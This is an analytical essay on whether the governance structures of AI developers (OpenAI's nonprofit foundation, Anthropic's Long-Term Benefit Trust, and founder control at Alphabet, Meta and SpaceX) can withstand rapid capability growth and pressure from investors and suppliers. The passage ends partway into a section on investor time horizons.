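# Whether the Governance Structures of AI Developers Can Last Through Rapid Capability Growth and Investor Pressure

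## How AI developers are governed and what it means for that to last

The governance structure of an AI developer is the legal and contractual rules that determine who appoints its directors, who can overrule whom, and for what purpose. These rules draw more attention in AI than at most companies because the founders of several leading developers believed the technology was too consequential to leave to the profit motive, and structured their companies accordingly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave a group of outside trustees the power to elect most of its directors.

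Both companies made these choices when they were small and their models were weak. By late 2026, their models improve within months, investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, and Anthropic is publicly traded. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, may be only years away. Whether the original arrangements can last under these pressures depends on what they are and what counts as lasting.

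### Boards, shares and missions

A corporation acts through its board of directors, a small group that chooses the chief executive and oversees the managers. Directors answer to the stockholders. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of its own design, explains that companies often pay directors in stock, and that stockholders elect directors, may remove them and may sue them for failing in their duties. Directors may care a good deal about the general public, but only stockholders have these rights, so the public cannot reappoint or dismiss them.

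A share normally carries two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights give the holder part of the profits, or part of the price if someone buys the company. Control rights let the holder decide or block what the company does, mainly by voting for directors. The traditional rule of one vote per share keeps the two in proportion. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members are mostly pension funds and other large American investors, adopted this rule as its first policy in 1985, according to *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), its letter to the rocket and AI company SpaceX.

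Founders get around the rule with share classes, which are kinds of stock that carry different rights. In the common version, the founders keep shares with ten votes each and the public buys shares with one. If the founders own a fraction *x* of all the shares, they outvote everyone else when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, which means *x* only has to pass one eleventh, or about 9%. Someone who can decide elections this way is a controlling shareholder. The practice is becoming more common. Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

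Super-voting shares protect a founder from investors, but they protect a company's mission only as long as the founder believes in it. This has led to interest in having a guardian, meaning a person or body that does not answer to investors and has the power to put the mission ahead of profit. Three legal forms are common in attempts to establish one.

The mildest structure is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. The PBC form legally protects directors who turn down profit, but it gives them no particular reason to do so because stockholders still elect them. Anthropic cited this as its reason for wanting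 more than a PBC.

A nonprofit parent goes further. A nonprofit has no owners who may take its profits, and its board must pursue its stated purpose. It becomes a parent when it has the right to appoint a for-profit company's directors. The company can then sell investors shares that carry a claim on its profits, while the nonprofit continues to appoint the directors.

Anthropic chose a purpose trust instead. In an ordinary trust, the trustees look after property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim and has no beneficiaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes Anthropic's, which the three drafted as the company's outside lawyers. Five trustees hold a special class of stock, worth almost nothing as an investment, and use it to elect directors. The company picked the first trustees. Sitting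 trustees choose later ones, much as at a nonprofit hospital, but must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment. Because no beneficiary can sue, someone else must be able to enforce the trust, and the agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. This is odd, because the trustees are there to check the same managers and investors who can hold them to the mission.

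Anthropic justified these measures by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it might do them, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot bargain in this way. The larger the externalities, the worse the ordinary rules serve outsiders. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before, and expected law and custom to lag well behind.

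The same founders also held that they could not do useful safety research without building frontier models. Without that belief, they might have stayed with a nonprofit and donations. But frontier models cost more than sales bring in. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for the first nine months of 2026, which show an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will ask investors for patience during its first years on the stock market while it spends billions more. To raise the money, the founders tried to sell cash-flow rights and keep control rights. Investors have mostly accepted this arrangement. Even the Council of Institutional Investors, which objected to nearly every governance term in SpaceX's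 offering, did not doubt that SpaceX could raise the money.

### Five developers in late 2026

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | The Foundation, which also owns part of the company |
| Anthropic | Listed PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on the other three | The trust, which has no financial stake |
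| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's stockholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold 52.7% of votes | None |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, with over 61% of votes | None |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Ordinary company, listed in 2026 | Elon Musk, with over 82% of votes | None |

OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by campaigners who followed the restructuring closely, describes its right to fire them as non-exclusive.

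Anthropic has both a guardian (the trust) and a controlling group (its seven co-founders). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the trust elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors.

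The other three developers rely on founders. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, so they control the company together but neither does alone. A shareholder motion, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, puts their combined ownership at less than 11%, which is close to what one would expect if their shares carry ten votes each. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) describes Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, as the controlling shareholder. A similar motion, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, puts his share of the votes at 61%.

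SpaceX took over Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board as a separate class, in addition to voting with other shareholders. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that Musk held more than 82% of the votes on the eve of the listing. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk from the board, and he holds most of those shares.

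Lévesque, a law professor who compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks these differences matter rather little. In Lévesque's account, the companies share the belief that AI is too important for purely corporate incentives, but they settle conflicts in favour of financial interest because they keep needing investors' money to train and run models. If that is right, a company's legal form could survive unchanged while what it was meant to secure disappeared. A useful definition of durability therefore has to cover more than the legal documents.

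### Three parts of durability

A governance structure is durable to the extent that it keeps its formal powers, remains able to use them in practice, and stays suited to the decisions it faces. Strength in one of these does not make up for the lack of another.

The guardian's formal powers are its rights under the charter, share terms and contracts to elect, dismiss, veto or demand information. Whether it still has these rights is the easiest part to check, although outsiders cannot always do so. Anthropic's trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, a few weeks before the company filed its prospectus, so loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the web forum LessWrong, had to infer from other documents how stockholders might dissolve the trust.

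Practical ability depends on whether the people with the power are willing to act and have the information, time and filled seats they need to do so. The same post gives an example. The trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of its four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders, with a rule that the chief executive breaks ties. The trust therefore lacked the majority that the charter entitled it to, although the trustees could have filled the seat whenever they agreed on a candidate.

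Willingness is harder to observe. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called choosing five trustees for such a task "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". No charter can remove that risk, but rules on pay, terms and outside interests can reduce it.

Fitness is how well a power suits the decision it is meant to control. The right to elect directors suits slow questions, such as what kind of person should run the company or whether it should merge with a rival. It is much less suited to a dispute over next week's model release, because new directors would have to take their seats, learn the facts and outvote the others before anything changed. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate for deferring to the board on the final decision about whether Anthropic releases a powerful but possibly dangerous model. OpenAI's Foundation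 has a more suitable power on paper, because it has a committee that can halt a release directly.

A governance structure that nobody can amend keeps its formal powers for ever but may become unfit for its purpose within a few years, so durability is different from rigidity. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in 2023. It wanted an arrangement that people could not easily undo when the stakes were high, but thought it unlikely that anyone would get this right at the first attempt.

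Its answer was to allow several kinds of amendment, which Morley and colleagues describe. The trustees and the stockholders can change the trust together. The trustees and the board could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, presumably because the trustees would then in effect be making agreements with themselves. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. This last rule is a failsafe, which critics call a kill switch. The required supermajority rises as the trust's power grows, on the theory that the company will have learned more by then and have less need to experiment.

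Investors also argue against permanent control. The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX for a sunset, a date on which the ten-vote shares would become ordinary ones, and suggested seven years after the listing unless each class of stockholders voted to extend. The Council objects that entrenched control outlives the reasons for it. That objection applies to guardians too, whether or not one shares the Council's concern for shareholder value, because trustees who answer to nobody and whose powers never expire could also go wrong.

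Whether a governance structure is durable or merely rigid depends mostly on who must agree to a change and when they can make it. Amendments can be a sign of health if the guardian has to consent to them. But a structure is weak, however rarely it is amended, if the guardian's opponents can change it on their own during a dispute.

### Five ways to fail

Repeal is the plainest route. Those with the power to do so abolish the guardian or cancel its rights through a failsafe vote, a merger or a new charter. Repeal leaves a record and people usually notice, so it may be the least likely route for a company that values its reputation. But the possibility of repeal can still make a guardian cautious.

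A structure can also fail by dilution, when someone creates new rights that weaken existing ones without changing their wording. Morley and colleagues described a trust that would in time elect three of Anthropic's five directors. The board has since grown to seven, and the trust's entitlement has grown to four. If the entitlement had stayed at three, the trust would have lost its majority. The founders' special share is a less clear case. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the company's leaders had never had extra votes before and that the purpose was to insulate them from outside shareholders. The share took no seat away from the trust. But the trustees now deal with a single bloc that holds a majority of the general vote, and the founders will determine whether it protects the trustees or competes with them for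 control.

Capture can happen without any change to the rules, when the guardians come to see matters as the managers or investors do, through friendship, dependence, money or long exposure to one side of the argument. OpenAI's two boards raise this concern because, when the company restructured, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business that the Foundation oversees. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of both boards in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented the Foundation's shareholding as an advantage because the nonprofit has more to give away when the business does better. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Both can be right, because the stake pays for the charity's work and also gives the charity a reason not to slow the business down.

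The company has taken some steps against this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, has no vote on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, on the same terms. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and was one of the first five trustees at Anthropic, which suggests that the developers consider few people qualified for such posts.

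With bypass, the guardian stays independent and keeps all its powers, but others make the decisions that matter. Stokel-Walker recounts that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether it is safe enough to release. This division of labour is sensible as long as difficult cases also reach the committee that can overrule the chief executive. If managers came to treat those cases as routine, the committee would keep its authority but have little to review. A company could also bypass a guardian whose powers covered only public release by keeping a model for internal use.

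A governance structure can become obsolete without anyone acting in bad faith, because the world changes and its powers no longer fit. A committee with the same members and mandate as a year earlier can be less able to do its job. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation, he said that capabilities had advanced very rapidly over the past year while alignment remained a hard technical problem, which made the safety committee's job both more important and more difficult.

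The five failures overlap in practice. For example, capture makes bypass easier because friendly guardians do not ask where decisions are now being made. When the failures come in small steps, the result is drift, in which the company gradually moves from its mission towards profit without formally repealing the mission.

### Three hard cases

An unused veto is not evidence that oversight is working or failing. Stokel-Walker describes a 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general that lets the company's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the committee went ten years without halting a release, it might be because managers knew what it would stop and did not propose it. The members might instead lack the nerve to halt a release, or never hear of the ones that deserved it. Outsiders could not tell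 these explanations apart without smaller signs, such as a postponed launch, an extra round of tests demanded by the committee, or a member who asked unwelcome questions and kept the seat.

Using a power also does not prove that it is durable. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. A later review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, so the affair is weak evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model. It is better evidence that directors can lose their seats for using their power. A power that they can use only once for this reason passes the test on paper but does badly on practical ability.

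A company may also rewrite a commitment for a good reason, as Anthropic did before creating its trust. In 2021, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the interval to have lawyers look for weaknesses and rebuild the design as a trust. It seems wrong to count this as a failure of durability just because the text changed. The change came before the committee had any decision to make, so it overturned none, and the trust kept the same job.

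A company might waive a required safety test a week before a launch because the test has turned out to be badly designed. The reason may be sound, but the company is changing a rule just when the rule has become inconvenient, and people under commercial pressure are good at finding sound reasons. The change would be acceptable if a guardian who was free to refuse agreed to it, and if the replacement constrained the company at least as much. Without both conditions, an observer cannot tell from a single case whether the company is fixing its rules or weakening them. A series of well-argued revisions that all loosen the company's obligations, however, would be fair evidence of drift.

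Finally, a body may keep all its powers but learn of decisions too late to use them. If it hears of a decision *n* days before the decision becomes irreversible, and needs *r* days to understand the issue, meet and act, it can intervene in time only if *n* is at least as large as *r*. Anthropic's trustees have some protection here. The company must notify them in advance of certain actions, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, something no later vote could undo. They may also request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though Morley and colleagues note that the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidences or to avoid plainly excessive effort. But the trustees exert influence mainly by choosing directors, who must then act themselves, and this extra step increases *r*. Rapid progress reduces *n* because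 companies make decisions at shorter notice, and increases *r* because the models take longer to understand.

A lawyer who examined such a body would find nothing missing, but it has still failed under the three-part definition. The remedy depends on why it failed. If managers withheld information, the body lacked the practical ability to use its powers, and it needs better access or different managers. If everyone followed the procedure but the procedure was too slow, the body's powers no longer fit and need to be amended.

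## Control rights and leverage over an AI developer

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, two of its largest owners had no ordinary vote. Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The co-founders' special share, by contrast, has votes but earns nothing. Cash-flow rights and control rights are rarely this separate. But even without votes, an investor can decline to invest again and a supplier can stop supplying, so a developer can keep all its control rights and still make its decisions under pressure from others.

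### Decisions that no contract covers

Economists approach this problem through the theory of incomplete contracts. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), began from the fact that no contract can provide for every event. Contracts leave out events that nobody imagines, that would cost too much to describe, or that a court could not verify. Grossman and Hart called the power to decide what to do in these cases the residual right of control, and they defined ownership as holding that right.

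*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the social mission and the brand's integrity, while Unilever ran operations and finance. In 2021 the board decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Although the licence was a business matter, the board also saw it as a moral one, and the two sides fought over it for years.

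Residual control matters even when the parties can renegotiate, because it affects what each side gets if talks fail. Suppose a developer and a funder can create value *V* by continuing together. If they part, the developer gets *d* and the funder gets *f*. If they agree to continue and split the gain equally, the developer receives *d* + ½(*V* − *d* − *f*), or ½(*V* + *d* − *f*). With *V* at 100 and *f* at 10, a developer that could get 80 elsewhere ends up with 85, while one that has the same legal rights but would get nothing elsewhere ends up with 45.

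People foresee this and hesitate to make investments that would leave them dependent on someone else. A developer that spends a year adapting its software to one supplier's chips has lowered its own *d*. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and John Moore extended the argument to many people and assets, and showed that whoever controls an asset also gains influence over the people who need it to be productive. AI researchers need huge amounts of computing power (or "compute"), so its owners have some influence over them. Researchers also have influence over the company, because nobody can own them and a company that depends on a few hundred of them can lose them.

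### When control should pass to the investor

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), asked who should have residual control when a founder with no money needs an investor. In their model, the investor cares only about the financial return, while the founder also cares about something else, such as independence or a mission. Once the company is running, conditions turn out to be good or bad. A court cannot observe these conditions, but the contract can depend on a related signal, such as profits or a missed payment.

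In a made-up example of the result, a project costs 72 to start, good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the investor owns all the cash-flow rights.

| Conditions | Continue the project | Sell the company |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 70 in money, plus 60 in mission value to the founder | 100 in money |
| Bad | 20 in money, plus 30 in mission value to the founder | 80 in money |

The combined value to the founder and the investor is higher if the project continues in good conditions (130 against 100) and is sold in bad ones (80 against 50). An investor in control would sell in both, and the founder has no money to buy the right to continue. A founder in control would continue in good conditions and would agree to sell in bad ones only for a payment of at least 30. The investor would then get 70 in good conditions and at most 50 in bad ones, an average of no more than 60, and so would not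 fund the project. If the founder has control after a good signal and the investor after a bad one, the investor averages 75 and funds the project, and whoever is in control makes the better choice.

Aghion and Bolton argued for shifting control this way only under some conditions. The founder can keep control throughout if what the founder wants rises and falls with the total value, and the investor can have it throughout if the financial return does. Contingent control is useful when neither is true and the signal is reliable enough. With ordinary debt, for example, the borrower runs the company until it misses a payment, and then the lender gains power over it.

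The right signal for an AI developer is hard to identify. The model includes only the interests of the founder and the investor, but a guardian is meant to represent the public as well, so there are three candidates for control. The guardian's judgement matters most when profit and public safety conflict most sharply, which is probably when the developer's AI models are very capable and its business is doing very well. The good news that leaves the founder in charge in the standard model might therefore be the reason to give a guardian more power at an AI developer.

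One possible trigger for a change of control is a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting the definition brings extra safety rules into force but does not change who controls the company. The measure would currently make a poor trigger because Anthropic makes the estimate itself and would have a reason to bias it, though outside evaluators could help. A serious accident would be easier to verify but might come too late. Vague milestones invite litigation, which was a risk in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft when it tied important rights to the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

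### The formal rights of investors

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which carries negotiated rights that ordinary shares lack.

A board seat gives an investor a director who votes and sees confidential papers. Some investors instead accept an observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote. No supplier has the right to fill a seat on Anthropic's board.

Protective provisions give preferred stockholders a veto over certain acts, typically a sale of the company, a change to the charter or the issue of shares that rank ahead of theirs. The veto lets them block a plan but not impose one. Under Delaware law, even holders of non-voting stock have a minimal veto, because they vote as a class on charter amendments that would worsen the rights attached to their shares. Anthropic accordingly describes its Class N stock as non-voting "except as otherwise required by law".

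Conversion rights let an investor turn preferred stock or a loan into common stock. The holder has a creditor's safety while the company is weak and an owner's gains once it succeeds. Amazon lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, and $6.2 billion in principal remained outstanding when Anthropic listed. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the notes convert at about $3.37 a share, compared with the $83 the public paid. At that rate, Amazon's claim was worth about $152.8 billion.

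Redemption rights let investors demand their money back on a set date or after a set event. Growing companies have usually spent the money, so the right can be powerful even if nobody uses it. A company that cannot repay has to offer something else, often control.

Anti-dilution rights protect an investor if the company later sells shares at a lower price. The common version replaces the old conversion price *P* with *P* × (*A* + *B*) / (*A* + *C*), where *A* is the number of shares before the new sale, *B* is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and *C* is the number actually issued. If a company with 100 million shares sold stock at $10 and now raises $100 million at $5, *B* is 10 million and *C* is 20 million, so the investor's conversion price falls to about $9.17. A harsher version, the full ratchet, cuts it to $5, which doubles the number of shares the investor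 receives on conversion. Founders and staff bear the cost, so any decision that depresses the share price, as a long safety pause could, becomes more expensive for the people who make it.

Most of these rights end when a company goes public, because preferred stock then normally converts into common stock. Leverage from money, contracts and staff continues after the listing.

### Funding in stages and OpenAI's two conditional rounds

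An investor who pays in instalments can review the results before each payment and ask for changes, even without a board seat. The company negotiates while its cash is running down. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who argues that venture investors can use staged funding to push a developer to make safety a lower priority.

OpenAI's funding rounds of 2024 and 2025 are the clearest case so far of investors' leverage over an AI developer. In October 2024 the company announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Investors received convertible notes, which Reuters reported would become shares only if OpenAI restructured and removed its cap on investors' returns. If it failed to do both within two years, investors could reclaim their money or renegotiate the price. CNBC had reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue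 of $3.7 billion, so repayment would have strained its finances.

The next round involved more money and a shorter deadline. On 31 March 2025 OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led it, said the first $10 billion would come in April and the other $30 billion in December. But the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025, regardless of how its sales or models had progressed. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion in December.

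In Aghion and Bolton's model, the signal reflects how the project is going. OpenAI's investors instead set a task for the company, which it could complete only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object. They also gained no right to elect directors. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank still paid in full. SoftBank's condition seems to have been mainly about cash-flow rights, meaning ordinary shares with no limit on returns. This is evidence that large investors do not always insist on control and that they can get a lot without it, since a nonprofit rewrote its structure on its investors' timetable.

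### Suppliers who are also shareholders

At Anthropic, financial pressure comes less from venture investors than from the companies that provide its chips and data centres. Class N stock, designed with these partners in mind, has the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no ordinary vote. It generally converts to Class A, and so gains a vote, if the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Even if every Class N share were sold this way, the founders would still outvote all other shareholders.

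Anthropic (2026) reported on 20 November that seven technology companies had bought about $26.0 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC $500 million. Cape Fear Advisors puts the purchases at 2.37% of the company, so they would have brought little voting power in any case, and the buyers' contracts matter more.

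Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google offered Anthropic up to $20 billion of further financing until December 2030. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months, and that Google may defer the money if revenue falls short of the targets. Amazon offered up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each tied to a milestone for computing capacity. These conditions reward sales and the use of chips. A developer that held back a model for a year on safety grounds might fail to meet them when it needed the money. Anthropic says that it has always exceeded the revenue targets.

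The listing loosened some of these ties. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that Google's $10 billion purchase counted against its earlier promise, leaving another $10 billion available on conditions. AMD's purchase used up half of its promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic deployed AMD's chips. Anthropic therefore received $12.5 billion at once and no longer has to meet any conditions for that money.

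Broadcom is a lender to Anthropic and a shareholder in it, and also leases it equipment for about $125.2 billion over five years. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher.

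SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, has more direct leverage over Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX's AI subsidiary, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running. From early 2027, according to Zinner, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. A competitor will then be able to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic has some protection because SpaceX would lose a very large customer by doing so.

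The cloud companies also bring in customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces. Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

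Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things. The broadest total comes from the amended prospectus of 2 November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) separates out the part that Anthropic must pay the three big cloud companies even if it doesn't use the capacity. Other totals appeared in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), and *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* (The Information).

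| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after 30 September 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure | Rijo |
| $517 billion | Compute deals made over 11 months | The Information |
| $417 billion | Future leases of compute and infrastructure, from the October filing | Hoffman and colleagues |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed by 30 June 2026 that had not yet started | Global Data Center Hub |
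| $276.2 billion | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |

The $276.2 billion is part of the $895.4 billion, so adding them would count the smaller amount twice. The larger figure excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031. Microsoft's minimum rose from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion between the November amendment and the final prospectus.

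The minimum payments put pressure on a guardian even if no supplier complains. Anthropic can leave the three cloud contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, although it can drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Withdrawing a model would therefore reduce revenue quickly and leave most of the bills in place.

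Anthropic could bear this for now. About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on that date and has since raised about $117 billion after fees. Even if Anthropic sold nothing, this money would cover the year's commitments about three and a half times, not counting wages and other costs. The pressure is likely to grow as the cash runs down, since the commitments run for up to two decades.

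Suppliers depend on Anthropic too. Sean estimates that Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19% of the contracted future revenue of Amazon's cloud business. Google's stake was worth about $147 billion at the offering price. A supplier that cut off Anthropic would reduce its own contracted revenue and damage its investment, so the threat is not very credible except in an extreme dispute. Zinner also cautions that these contract rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

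### Staff paid in shares

Employees of AI developers often hold much of their wealth in company stock. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, calls such employees "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about the mission. As Hart and Moore's argument implies, their leverage comes from the threat to leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and most of the staff threatened to quit, a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion was at risk.

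Many staff joined because of the mission, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, so staff are not simply a lobby for profit. But Fried and Reiter recount that the researchers who seemed most concerned with safety eventually left OpenAI after the 2023 dispute, some to found possible competitors. Those who stayed were presumably more comfortable with the company's direction.

Anthropic has also given its employees a formal role through Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries votes on only a few matters. Employees lose it if they join a rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Listing the company lets employees eventually sell shares on the market and spread their risk, so no single board decision need threaten their savings. They can also see every day how the company's decisions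 affect the share price.

### Whether capital ends up in control

Several scholars have argued that whoever supplies the capital will end up in control, regardless of the charter. Fried and Reiter call this the standard critique of guardians. They quote the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who wrote of OpenAI that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". The argument depends on four premises: the developer has to keep raising outside money, it cannot easily replace a funder who refuses, funders prefer profit when it conflicts with the mission, and the developer's leaders would rather accept the funders' terms than grow more slowly.

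OpenAI fitted the first premise well in 2024 and 2025, but Anthropic fits it less well after its listing. Mowshowitz notes that before the offering, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. Its commitments are so large that it may need outside money again, but it does not need any particular investor's money next year.

The usual reply to the critique, aimed at the second premise, is that a company with many eager funders can refuse terms it dislikes, which means that *d* is high in the bargaining formula. Anthropic had many such funders. The Singaporean state investor GIC listed six co-leaders and more than fifteen other significant investors in one of Anthropic's 2026 rounds. The public offering then sold at $83 a share, above the advertised range of $70 to $78, although buyers knew that the founders and the trust would choose the board between them.

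However, competition among funders lets a company refuse a demand that only one of them makes, not one that they all share. In 2024 OpenAI was popular enough to ask its investors not to back certain rivals, as Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported. But nearly every investor wanted uncapped shares, and OpenAI still accepted the condition that it restructure.

Capital is also easier to replace than compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. This was a main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. A developer that had to replace a large supplier at short notice would probably pay even more, if it could find the capacity at all. The critique therefore applies more strongly to suppliers of compute than to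 suppliers of capital, though several companies supply Anthropic with both.

The last premise did not hold at OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed Altman despite the great risk to investors. Fried and Reiter conclude from that episode that guardians may do too much as well as too little. The board's defeat suggests that leaders willing to defy funders also need the staff's support.

Eager funders are a developer's best protection, but their eagerness depends on growth and may not last. A guardian who halts an important model for safety reasons would interrupt that growth. Some funders would then hold back, *d* would fall, and the company would have to bargain with the remaining funders while its minimum payments continued. Unconditional cash raised beforehand would help the guardian more than having had many eager investors the year before.

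## Investor time horizons

How long investors would support a developer that paused a model depends partly on when they plan to sell. An investor's time horizon includes both how long they expect to hold a stake and the period over which they judge its return, which can differ. For example, a pension fund may hold a share for thirty years but review the manager who chose it every year, in which case the manager will probably act on the shorter period.

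### Who holds the shares, and for how long

| Holder | Usual horizon | Common reasons to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | Up to about ten years | The fund must return money to its backers |
| Sovereign or pension fund | Decades, in principle | A new strategy or a need for cash |
| Strategic partner | As long as the business relationship is useful | A break with the company, or better uses for the money |
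| Employee | Until the next chance to sell | Taxes, a house, too much wealth in one stock |
| Index fund | Indefinite | The company leaves the index, or savers withdraw |
| Trader | Seconds to months | A change in the price |

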